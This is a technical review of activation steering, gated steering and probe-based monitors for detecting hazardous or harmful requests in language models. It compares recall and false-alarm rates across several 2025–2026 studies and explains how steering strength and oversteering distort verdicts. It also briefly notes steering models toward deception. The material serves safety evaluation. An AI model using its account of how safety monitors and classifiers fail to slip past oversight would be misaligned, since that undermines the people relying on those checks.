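In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of steering on 400 messages and notes about patients, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Two language models recommended a response to each, and a program searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" to decide whether the model had detected the hazard. Before steering, the general-purpose model Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards. The other model, Steerling-8B, computes scores for thousands of named concepts, and a user can change these scores.

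The most successful method used a vector from the average activation on missed hazards to the average on detected ones. The researchers added it to Qwen's activations at layer 23 and used the same kind of vector at layer 22. The table shows the hazards each method recovered and the correct detections it lost.

| Intervention | Missed hazards recovered | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
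| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 hazard features of a sparse autoencoder clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling results don't support a hazard-specific effect, because random concepts did about as well. Steering the sparse autoencoder's features changed no verdicts. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the autoencoder may also have been poor. They trained it only on text from the 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, which is far from sparse.

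At strength 10, the layer 23 vector raised Qwen's recall from 45% to 56%. Basu and colleagues' tables give the false alarm rate only for Qwen without steering, which flagged 40 of 256 benign cases (16%). If Qwen's underlying scores for hazardous and benign cases followed bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold enough to reach 56% recall would raise the false alarm rate to about 23%. Steering made Qwen better at separating hazardous from benign cases only if it produced fewer false alarms than that. The vector came entirely from hazardous cases, so nothing in its construction would prevent it from raising alarms on benign ones.

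The recall figures also depend on the list of phrases the group used to decide whether Qwen had flagged a hazard. With a broader list, the unsteered model missed 39 hazards instead of 79. About half of the original misses were therefore answers that recommended urgent action in different words, and steering could have recovered some of them just by changing Qwen's phrasing.

A probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the activations contain much more information about hazards than the model's responses reflect. The score probably overstates how well the activations represent danger, because most of the hazardous and benign cases came from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases came from real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only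 the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83, which is lower than the probe's.

### Correcting verdicts without changing activations

Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor instead of steering. Sandoval and Topcu tested a related method in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) and did report both kinds of error. They trained two probes on a safety classifier's activations, one for cases the classifier labelled safe and one for cases it labelled unsafe. Each probe estimates the probability that the verdict conflicts with the operator's policy. If that probability exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict. They call this steering the classifier, although the method doesn't change the classifier's activations.

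Sandoval and Topcu applied the method to three classifiers on two datasets of prompts and responses. Across the six combinations, it caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. The share of safe items blocked changed by between −5.3 and +7.0 percentage points, falling in three combinations. Overall agreement with the policy rose in all six, with the largest increase, from 79% to 92%, for a classifier called Beaver on one dataset. The policy labels came from a language model, but they also checked the corrected verdicts against human labels that they hadn't used in training.

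Using separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts improved agreement over a single probe in all 60 paired comparisons. The two probes detect different errors, since a wrong "safe" verdict misses a hazard and a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks a harmless request.

These results don't directly apply to rare hazards. An increase of 7 percentage points in blocked safe items would mean about 70,000 more false alarms in a million mostly harmless requests. The probes' probabilities also depend on how common unsafe items were in the data used to calibrate them. If hazards are much rarer in real traffic, "safe" verdicts with an estimated 50% chance of being wrong will be wrong much less often than that, so the operator would have to recalibrate the probes before reversing verdicts at that level.

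## Gates that act only when a hazard feature is active

Steering every request tends to raise the scores of harmless requests along with those of hazardous ones. Conditional steering tries to avoid this by reading the activations first and changing them only if they suggest a hazard. It works in four steps:

1. Run the request through the model and read the activations at one or more layers.
2. Compute a score from them and compare it with a set value.
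3. If the score passes, steer the activations at later layers. Otherwise, leave them alone.
4. Let the model go on to its verdict, or to an answer or a refusal.

Most of the published gates belong to the model that answers, so a refusal serves as the alarm.

### Conditional Activation Steering

Lee and colleagues call their method Conditional Activation Steering, or CAST. To build its condition vector, they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts covering 45 kinds of harm, and paired each with an ordinary instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens and took the first principal component, the direction along which these averages varied most. That direction separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones only if the difference between them is the largest source of variation. They built the refusal vector the same way, from instructions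 followed by the opening words of either a refusal or a compliant answer.

A search then tried each layer in the first half of the model with a range of thresholds, opening the gate either above or below the threshold. It kept the combination with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In Hermes 2 Pro, which has 32 layers, the gate reads layer 7, and the refusal vector is added at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24. The gate checks only the prompt. If it opens, CAST adds the refusal vector at every step of generating the answer.

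The group tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of each that the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, gated | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
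| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |

Without a gate, steering made most of the models refuse nearly everything. On these prompts, ungated steering lowered Hermes 2 Pro's separation (d′) from about 1.5 to 0.7, while gated steering raised it to 2.9.

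However, the test was easy because the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions rather than ones that resembled harmful requests. The group also counted any answer containing listed words such as "illegal", "violence" or "harm" as a refusal. A model could easily use one of these words while complying with a harmful request, so the refusal rates on harmful prompts are probably too high, with or without steering.

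*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), by a different group, had less success with the same procedure on three small models. The best gates reached an F1 of only 70–73%, while a gate that always opened would score 67% on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The gates often failed to open, so CAST reduced toxic output only slightly, especially in Gemma 2 2B.

### The errors of the whole system

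Let G be the share of hazardous inputs that open the gate. Let S be the share that the final verdict flags with steering, and U the share it flags without. If the gate and the verdict err independently within each class, then

recall = G·S + (1 − G)·U

The same formula gives the false alarm rate when G, S and U are the rates for harmless inputs.

Suppose the gate has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The verdict flags 50% of hazardous inputs without steering and 95% with it, and for harmless inputs these rates are 2% and 60%. Then

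recall = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 90.5%

false alarm rate = 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.6%

| System | Recall | False alarm rate | False alarms per million harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, unsteered | 50% | 2% | 20,000 |
| Verdict, always steered | 95% | 60% | 600,000 |
| Verdict, steered if the gate opens | 90.5% | 2.6% | 25,800 |
| Gate alone | 90% | 1% | 10,000 |

Gated steering is far better than the unsteered verdict, but in this example the improvement comes entirely from the gate. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the unsteered verdict's threshold until it had a 2.6% false alarm rate would raise its recall only to 54%. The gate alone (last row) catches almost as many hazards as gated steering with well under half the false alarms, and it would catch 95% if its threshold were lowered until it also had a 2.6% false alarm rate. Steering itself makes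 the verdict worse here, cutting its d′ from 2.05 to 1.39.

The results for CAST look similar. Solving the formula for G suggests that the gate in Hermes 2 Pro opened on about 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones. Using the open gate as the alarm would therefore have worked about as well as the full system, which refused 83.3% of harmful prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones. The gate's estimated recall is 76–83% in six of the seven models. The calculation fails for Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused slightly more harmful prompts with gated steering than with constant steering.

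An operator who only wants an alarm can start with the gate's score. If the model also answers the inputs, steering can make it refuse when the gate detects a hazard.

The worked example assumes that the gate and the verdict fail independently. Without that assumption, if steering never removes a flag, recall could be anywhere between 85% and 95%, and the false alarm rate between 2% and 3%, depending on how often the two fail on the same inputs. An evaluator can measure this overlap by recording both the gate's decision and the final verdict for every input. To isolate the gate's contribution, *PatchBench* (2026) compares CAST with a version that always steers, using the same refusal vector and strength for both.

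### When a gate adds information

A gate that uses the same score as the final detector does no more than change the detector's threshold. Suppose a linear detector flags scores above 3, and a gate adds 2 to any score above 2. A request that scores 2.5 rises to 4.5 and is flagged, while one that scores 1.5 is unchanged. The system flags every request that originally scored above 2 and no others, just as the detector would without steering if its threshold were 2. Other choices of gate and strength give a different threshold, but they can't change how the requests rank by score.

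One method in use comes close to this kind of gate. Angular Steering rotates an activation towards a feature instead of adding a vector, and *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a variant that rotates the activation only when it already points in the feature's direction. The gate and the intervention depend on the same feature, so the gate adds no second source of evidence.

A gate helps if it captures something about the hazard that the final score misses. If d₁ and d₂ are the d′ values of the two scores, both follow bell curves, and their correlation within each class is ρ, the best weighted sum of the two has

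d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose each score alone has a d′ of 2, which means 37% recall at a 1% false alarm rate. Combining two uncorrelated scores raises d′ to 2.83 and recall to 69%. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, combining them raises d′ only to 2.05 and recall to 39%. A gate can't beat these figures, because it reduces one of the scores to a yes or no.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to what it received, so neighbouring layers share much of their information and noise. Reading a different layer is therefore not enough by itself, although an earlier layer helps if later ones discard something useful. A different feature is more promising if it fails on different inputs. If a guard responds mainly to blunt wording, as Karne's did, a gate that responds to another sign of bluntness would add little evidence, but one that responds to the subject of the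 request could add more.

With a linear readout, gated steering also amounts to using two thresholds, a lower one for inputs that open the gate and a higher one for the rest. An operator can set both thresholds directly, without changing any activations.

### A gate recalibrated for low-resource languages

Language models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages that are rare in their training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models on the same prompts in 23 languages to find out whether they fail to detect the harm or detect it but don't refuse. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten widely used languages but 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

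A harm direction computed from the ten widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other six, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. But harmful prompts in those six languages scored lower on this direction, and fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. A threshold set on English or German would miss many of these prompts.

To build a gate, the group computed a harm direction for each of the ten languages and projected every prompt's activation onto the ten-dimensional space that these directions span. They trained a logistic regression on the ten resulting numbers, adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language to calibrate it. With g as the classifier's score and v as the harm direction pooled across the ten languages, scaled to length 1, the intervention is

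h′ = h + λv if g > τ

h′ = h − (h·v)v otherwise

Unlike CAST, this method changes the activations whether or not the gate opens. When the gate stays closed, the method removes the harm direction, which should make refusal less likely.

The table shows refusal rates averaged over the six languages. The group built both gates from the same data.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, CAST | Harmful, new gate | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, CAST | Harmless, new gate |
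|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8% | 28.9% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 74.2% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 30.0% | 6.5% |

The new gate improved separation in all three models. Calculated from these averages, d′ rose from 0.5 to 1.2 in Qwen, from 1.8 to 2.5 in Gemma and from 1.1 to 1.5 in Llama. With CAST, Llama refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than with the new gate, but it also refused 30% of the harmless ones, and d′ fell to 0.6.

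The 64 examples from the target language mattered most for Llama. Without them, Llama refused only 24.3% of harmful prompts, fewer than with no steering. Qwen and Gemma improved even without them.

Aziz and colleagues also recorded how often the gate opened on harmful prompts and what the model then did, so readers can check the independence assumption.

| Model | Harmful prompts that opened the gate | Refused when open | Refused when closed |
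|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.5% | 70% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.6% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9% | 61% | 20% |

Unsteered Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful prompts. If the gate's misses were independent of Gemma's, and a closed gate left the activations unchanged, Gemma would have refused about 70% of the prompts that the gate missed, but it refused only 9%. Either the gate tends to miss the prompts that Gemma would have answered anyway, or removing the harm direction suppressed refusals that Gemma would have given. These figures don't show which explanation is right, but in both cases the independence formula would overstate the system's performance.

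The table also shows which part of each system needs work. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures happened because the gate stayed closed, so a better gate could fix them. In Qwen, about two-thirds happened even though the gate opened. On Amharic prompts, for example, Qwen's gate opened on 83.6% of harmful requests, but the model refused only 32.2%. An operator could treat an open gate as the alarm instead of relying on a refusal, after measuring how often the gate opens on harmless prompts.

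In a further test on harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages, the gate reduced recall only slightly. Qwen refused 68.1% of the prompts with gated steering, 71.5% with constant steering, and 6.0% without steering. In the other two models, gating lowered the refusal rate by 4.0 and 2.0 percentage points compared with constant steering. The test used only harmful prompts, so it does not measure the gate's effect on harmless requests.

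The main test probably overstates how well the gate works. Its harmful prompts came from three collections of attacks and its harmless ones from Alpaca, so a classifier could tell them apart partly by style. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the answers, also overcounted refusals. In a sample of 600, it counted 146 where human annotators counted 127.

### Gates on single tokens

CAST averages over the prompt and sets its gate once. A gate can also switch on or off at each token. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, with features from sparse autoencoders. They wanted to stop GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B from writing toxic text, so they subtracted toxicity features instead of amplifying them.

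The researchers ran a string of profane and derogatory words through the autoencoders, picked the features that were active most strongly or most often, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand. A feature's gate opens when its activation exceeds 0.1 of its highest observed value. The per-token version subtracts the feature's direction only at the tokens where this happens. The per-input version steers the whole text if this happens at any token. Results did not differ significantly for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9. Toxicity features were inactive on most text, so the threshold mainly had to exclude values near zero.

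The test used 1,199 prompts that tend to lead to toxic continuations. In GPT-2, constant steering reduced toxicity most, followed by the per-input gate and then the per-token gate. But at strengths of 1.5 and above, constant steering made nearly all of GPT-2's output incoherent, while the gated versions kept more of it readable. In Gemma, both gates reduced toxicity nearly as much as constant steering, and the output mostly stayed as fluent as before.

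The effects on harmless inputs are less clear. Goyal and colleagues found that scores on seven general-ability benchmarks dropped by at most about 6 points, but they ran this test only with constant steering and with the features switched off, not with the gates. They also tested look-alikes by asking a chat version of Gemma harmless questions about toxic language, such as the history of a swear word. With the per-token gate, it answered much as it had before, except that it censored or garbled some of the offensive words. The group judged these answers by reading them and reported no false alarm rate.

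A gate that opens on any single token will open more often on longer inputs. If a feature exceeds its threshold on a harmless token with probability p, and tokens behave independently, the gate opens on a harmless text of n tokens with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A gate that opens on 1 in 10,000 harmless tokens will open on 9.5% of harmless texts that are 1,000 tokens long. The benign pool for a detector with such a gate therefore needs to include long requests.

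### Combining several conditions

A gate can require several conditions at once, or accept any one of them. Lee and colleagues joined condition vectors with "or" so that a model would refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. They also reversed a comparison so that the model refused everything except questions about health. It refused even subjects that were absent from the training data, such as gambling and malware. The operator of a specialised assistant could therefore block a hazard without examples of it, but the assistant would also refuse harmless requests outside its specialty.

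Suppose two conditions each hold, independently, for 95% of hazardous inputs and 5% of harmless ones. Requiring both gives 90% recall and a 0.25% false alarm rate. Accepting either gives 99.75% recall and a 9.75% false alarm rate. Adding a required condition can only remove alarms, so it tends to lower false alarms and raise misses. Raising a threshold does the same, but a second condition also adds new evidence. If the scores follow bell curves, a single condition strict enough for a 0.25% false alarm rate would catch only 69% of hazards.

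Look-alikes weaken this advantage because they tend to meet some of the conditions. If one condition is that the text concerns taxes, every harmless conversation about a tax return meets it. Only the other condition can then prevent a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate for these conversations returns to 5%.

Different layers can also supply the conditions. A prototype gate stores the average activation of harmless examples, μ₀, and of hazardous ones, μ₁, at each of several layers. It then checks which average a new input is closer to:

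‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)·h + constant

At any one layer, comparing the distances is thus the same as putting a threshold on the difference-in-means direction. The benefit has to come from combining layers, and it depends on how much noise they share. Adding up the distances averages out noise that differs between layers, while requiring every layer to meet its threshold makes the gate stricter. Unlike the single direction, the distances also show when an input is far from both prototypes and therefore unlike any of the examples. Such an input might be a new kind of hazard, so an operator may not want it to pass as harmless. It would pass under a gate that stays closed for unfamiliar inputs, like the reconstruction-error gate for images.

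In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built rules from 23 conditions they call cognitive elements, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxation. A small network uses activations from several layers to estimate which elements are present at each token. They trained the network on about 300 short texts per element. By default, an element counts as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation. The rule for scams that impersonate a tax authority requires both a threat and a discussion of taxation. The phishing rule requires the model to be creating content and at least one of three signs, such as telling someone to click a link. A rule can trigger a refusal or steering, but the researchers tested only detection.

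The test covered nine kinds of misuse, with 500 harmless look-alike conversations for each. Using activations from Mistral 7B, the rules had an average AUROC of 0.99 and a false alarm rate that rounded to zero. Classifiers trained directly on each kind of misuse averaged 0.97, with a false alarm rate of 7%. Part of the gap in false alarms may only reflect where the thresholds were. For phishing, though, the rule clearly separated the classes better, with an AUROC of 0.99 against 0.89, and the direct classifier flagged 35% of look-alikes. The tax scam rule was strict enough to miss some real scams, catching 86% of those in English.

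Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested CAST's gate as a detector, without the steering. It flagged an average of 60% of look-alikes, far more than the 2–7% of harmless prompts that models refused in Lee and colleagues' test. This test by a competitor may be unfair. On tax scams, the gate's AUROC was 0.08, so it ranked the conversations almost perfectly in reverse. CAST normally searches for the better direction of comparison, and reversing it would have given an AUROC of 0.92. In three other categories, the AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.60, so reversal would help little. In the remaining five, it was at least 0.82, but the gate still flagged 80% of look-alikes for phishing and 96% for online-shopping scams. A better threshold might have prevented many of these false alarms.

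GAVEL's low false alarm rate may not hold elsewhere. GPT-4.1 wrote the training texts, the misuse conversations and the look-alikes, so all three may share its style. In a comparison in the paper's appendix, the rules had false alarm rates of 14% on look-alikes for online-shopping scams and 9% on look-alikes for racism, while the main results show zero for both. On two sets of ordinary conversations, the rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. Any one of the nine rules can flag a conversation, so each rule can add false alarms. At a rate of 8.8%, a million ordinary conversations would produce 88,000 false alarms, and the operator would need stricter thresholds for the elements or a second check on flagged conversations.

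## Choosing the strength of the intervention

An operator who adds a steering vector, with or without a gate, has to choose its length. If the vector is too short, the verdicts stay the same, and if it is too long, the model stops working properly. Papers usually report the choice as a coefficient, such as 10, but the number means little unless the reader knows what it multiplies.

### Units for the gain

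Activations have a typical length, or norm, that varies between models and layers. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) reports norms of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B and about 188 at layer 24. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur et al., 2025) reports an average norm of 22 at the middle layer of MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. A steering vector of length 10 is therefore 45% as long as a typical activation at that layer of MAIRA-2, 13% at Gemma's layer 22 and 5% at its layer 24.

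A paper can report activation norms and still leave the unit of the steering coefficient unclear. Khan and colleagues found that steering at layer 24 produced mostly garbled text, and they attributed this to the larger norm there, which they say made the same coefficients apply about 2.5 times more force. But in their formula, h′ = h + αv, a larger activation norm makes the same αv a smaller relative change. Their explanation works only if their code also multiplied the coefficient by the norm.

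Coefficient scales can also differ between autoencoders. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) varied the coefficient from −180 to 300 on Gemma 2 9B and warns that this scale isn't comparable with the one for Llama 3.1 8B, because the two autoencoders normalise activations differently.

A better unit relates the push to values that the feature takes on real text. Three studies covered earlier each used a different one.

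| Unit | Vector added | Push at a strength of 1 | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum activation | k·f_max·d | The feature's highest recorded value | Goyal and colleagues, k from 0.5 to 2.5, subtracted |
| Mean shift | α·s·v | The average step from one group of texts to another | Karne, α up to 2 |
| Quantile difference | λv, with λ = Q₇₅(harmful) − Q₂₅(harmless) | From a low harmless score to a high harmful one | Aziz and colleagues, λ used as calculated |

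Here f_max is the highest value of the feature on the autoencoder's training text, s is the average length of the differences between paired texts, and Q₇₅ and Q₂₅ are the scores below which 75% and 25% of a group fall.

Goyal and colleagues first tried the feature's mean activation, then the mean plus two standard deviations. Fewer than 0.5% of the activations they sampled were above zero, so both values were close to zero and too small to reduce toxicity. The maximum activation avoids this problem, but it depends on a single extreme token and can only increase as more text is searched.

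Aziz and colleagues calculated their quantiles from ten widely used languages. They wanted to move harmful prompts in rarer languages into the range where the models normally refuse, without tuning a strength for each language. If both groups of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the mean shift equals d′ and the quantile difference equals d′ + 1.35. A direction with a d′ of 3 therefore gets a push of 4.35, and a direction that doesn't separate the groups at all still gets a push of 1.35.

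Such units give an operator a sensible range to search, but models still differ in how sensitive they are. Constant steering at 1.5 times the maximum activation made nearly all of GPT-2's output incoherent, while Gemma 2 2B stayed mostly fluent at 2.5 times. A factor that multiplies a feature doesn't need a unit, though its effect also varies between models. The attention intensity in the image experiments is a setting of the training loss, not a size.

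### Little effect, a useful range, then damage

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorts steered answers into three groups. An understeered answer doesn't include the intended concept, a successful one includes it and still addresses the prompt coherently, and an oversteered one no longer addresses the prompt coherently. As steering strength increases, a model's answers typically go from understeered to successful to oversteered.

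Khan and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on 100 refusal-related features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. No feature raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points at a coefficient of 1 or less. Twenty-three features did so at a coefficient of 2, another 39 at 3, another 25 at 5 and one more at 10. The remaining 12 did not do so at any coefficient tested. They also discarded about 24% of the outputs at this layer as degenerate, for example because one token was repeated more than 15 times in a row.

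In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours included personality traits, writing styles, imitations of public figures, and faults such as deception. A judge model rated how clearly each answer showed the behaviour, and these ratings peaked at low to moderate coefficients. Ratings for coherence and relevance fell from the start, even while the behaviour was becoming clearer, and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Over all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

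The best coefficient differed between behaviours. Some formatting styles benefited from stronger steering, while scores for personality traits and misaligned behaviours began to fall at lower coefficients. But the kind of behaviour isn't a dependable guide. In the sweep, personality traits had lower peaks than personas such as a pirate, but in the overall comparison they scored 91 and personas scored 67.

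The best coefficient also depended on how many examples were used to compute the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from more examples kept improving at higher ones. If this holds for hazards, a vector computed from a handful of hazardous examples will be useful over a narrower range of coefficients.

The right strength can also vary between inputs to the same detector. When Aziz and colleagues increased the steering strength in steps of 0.25 up to 3, refusals of harmful prompts peaked at a higher strength in rare languages than in widely used ones. An operator who tunes the strength on English alone may therefore steer too weakly on inputs in rare languages, where steering is most needed.

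### What damage looks like to a detector

Oversteering can be harder to notice in a detector than in a chatbot. A chatbot's text becomes visibly bad, but a detector may keep giving well-formed verdicts that no longer depend on the input. Aziz and colleagues found that refusals became almost unrelated to harmfulness in one test of AdaSteer, another steering method. When fitted to the same data as their own gate, AdaSteer made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 89% of harmful prompts in the six rare languages, up from 33% without steering, but also 88% of harmless prompts, up from 6%. Someone who measured only recall would have seen a large improvement, even though d′ fell from 1.1 to less than 0.1. The experiment doesn't isolate strength as the cause, and AdaSteer did much better when fitted to its original training data.

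Verdicts can also collapse towards "safe", as they did when Karne steered a guard with random vectors at twice the mean shift. Or the model may give no verdict, and then the result depends on how the evaluator scores nonsense. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so garbled answers without those phrases counted as compliance. The search's results matched an independent judge's on 78% of answers overall, but on only 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20.

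Other scorers make the opposite error and rate broken output as unsafe. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026), one steering method made a small Qwen model answer with a single fragment followed by blank spaces, and the judge models still rated 43% of its answers unsafe. If a detector's alarm depends on a second model that scores steered answers, such damage could cause misses or false alarms.

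An operator can detect some of this by recording token probabilities as well as the final verdict. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) tracks how next-token probabilities change as steering strength increases. For a guard model, the operator can track the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". If it drops well below 1, a substantial share of the probability has moved to tokens that are not verdicts.

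Strong steering can also push many scores to the maximum. Suppose it gives 95% of hazardous inputs and 3% of harmless ones a score that the computer rounds to exactly 1. No threshold can then flag only 1% of harmless inputs. The operator has to flag at least 3% of them or flag nothing, unless the system also stores the score before converting it to the range from 0 to 1.

### Predicting the strength from a feature's geometry

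A full sweep for every candidate feature takes a lot of computation, so Khan and colleagues looked for a way to predict which features need a large steering coefficient. For each feature, they measured α*, the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. They compared α* with two properties of the feature's direction in the autoencoder: its cosine similarity to the closest other feature, and its average similarity to the 50 closest, which they call neighbour density.

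The table gives rank correlations with α*, leaving out features that never reached the 10-point rise. A negative value means features with close neighbours needed smaller coefficients.

| Model and layer | Features in the autoencoder | Features compared | Neighbour density | Closest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 16,000 | 88 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 65,000 | 89 | −0.44 | −0.40 |
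| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 16,000 | 73 | −0.51 | −0.43 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 16,000 | 54 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,000 | 73 | −0.55 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 16,000 | 54 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 131,000 | 300 | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 131,000 | 300 | −0.22 | −0.16 |

The correlations at layer 24 of the 2B model weren't statistically significant. In Qwen3 8B, the correlations were close to zero among features that reached the mark. Features that never reached it tended to have closer neighbours, the opposite of the expected pattern.

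The proposed explanation is that a push along one feature also moves its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, adding α along the first adds about α·c along the second. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity to the closest neighbour averaged 0.39 in the smaller autoencoder and 0.55 in the larger one, so a push of 10 would move that neighbour by about 4 and 5.5 respectively. If the neighbours also promote refusal, their effects add up. In one set of 73 features, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

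The same reasoning suggests that features with close neighbours cause more side effects, but Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects and leave the question to future work. The correlations rank features by difficulty but don't provide a coefficient, and a regression on the same properties explained almost none of the variation in α*. The ranking still predicted α* better than a quick trial in the group's one comparison, which used the larger Gemma autoencoder. In that trial, the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1 had a correlation of only −0.34 with α*.

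A low α* isn't necessarily an advantage for a detector. The study measured refusals only on prompts from a safety benchmark, so a feature that raised refusals equally on harmless prompts would look just as easy to steer. An operator can use geometry to decide where to start a sweep, but not to decide whether a feature is worth amplifying.

### Side effects at one strength

Bouzid and colleagues measured the side effects of steering on radiology reports. They tried coefficients from 1 to 100 and settled on 10, which produced noticeable changes without making the reports too unlike normal ones. They then steered dozens of features, one at a time, on 7,906 chest X-ray studies. A judge model compared the reports written with and without steering. It gave each pair an on-target score for changes related to the feature's description and an off-target score for all other significant changes.

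Even the most precise feature produced on-target changes alone in only 11.3% of reports. A feature for fluid around the lungs produced both on-target and off-target changes in 27.4% of reports. Several others caused off-target changes in more than half of the reports and hardly any on-target changes. In one example, amplifying a feature described as notifying someone of findings by telephone made the model report a collapsed lung that its original report had ruled out. On average, about 35% of reports didn't change.

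These scores may exaggerate the side effects, because a more detailed steered report counted as a large off-target change when the original report said only that nothing had changed. The scores may also understate success, because steering a feature can't add a finding that the original report already contains.

Features that were active more often in the training data tended to have higher on-target scores (a correlation of 0.40 across 50 features). Steering may therefore work less well for rare hazards, whose features are seldom active. However, the study used the same coefficient for every feature, and some rare features may have needed a larger one. Testing each feature at several multiples of its own maximum activation would help show whether this explains their lower scores.

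### Choosing the strength and resetting the threshold

An invented example shows how the choice of measure can lead to steering too strongly. Without steering, harmless inputs have a mean score of 0 and hazardous ones 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless inputs. Steering raises both means without changing the standard deviations. At low strength it raises the hazardous mean more, but as strength increases further, the harmless mean catches up.

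| Strength | Mean score, harmless | Mean score, hazardous | Recall, old threshold | False alarms, old threshold | Accuracy if half the inputs are hazardous | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 57% | 1% | 78% | 57% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 81% | 2% | 89% | 72% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 92% | 9% | 91% | 65% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 98.5% | 57% | 71% | 37% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 51% | 3% |

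Recall at the old threshold keeps rising with strength, so it is highest at 8, where the detector flags nearly everything. Accuracy on a balanced test set is highest at 2, because the gain in recall outweighs the 9% false alarm rate. Only the last column shows that 1 is the best strength for an operator who can tolerate 1% false alarms.

A selection procedure can follow from this:

1. Set aside separate data for finding the direction, for development and for the final test. The development and test sets both need hazardous inputs, ordinary harmless inputs and look-alikes.
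2. Run the development inputs through the whole system, including any gate, at each combination of layer and strength. Include a strength of zero.
3. For each combination, reset the alarm threshold so that it flags the allowed share of the benign pool.
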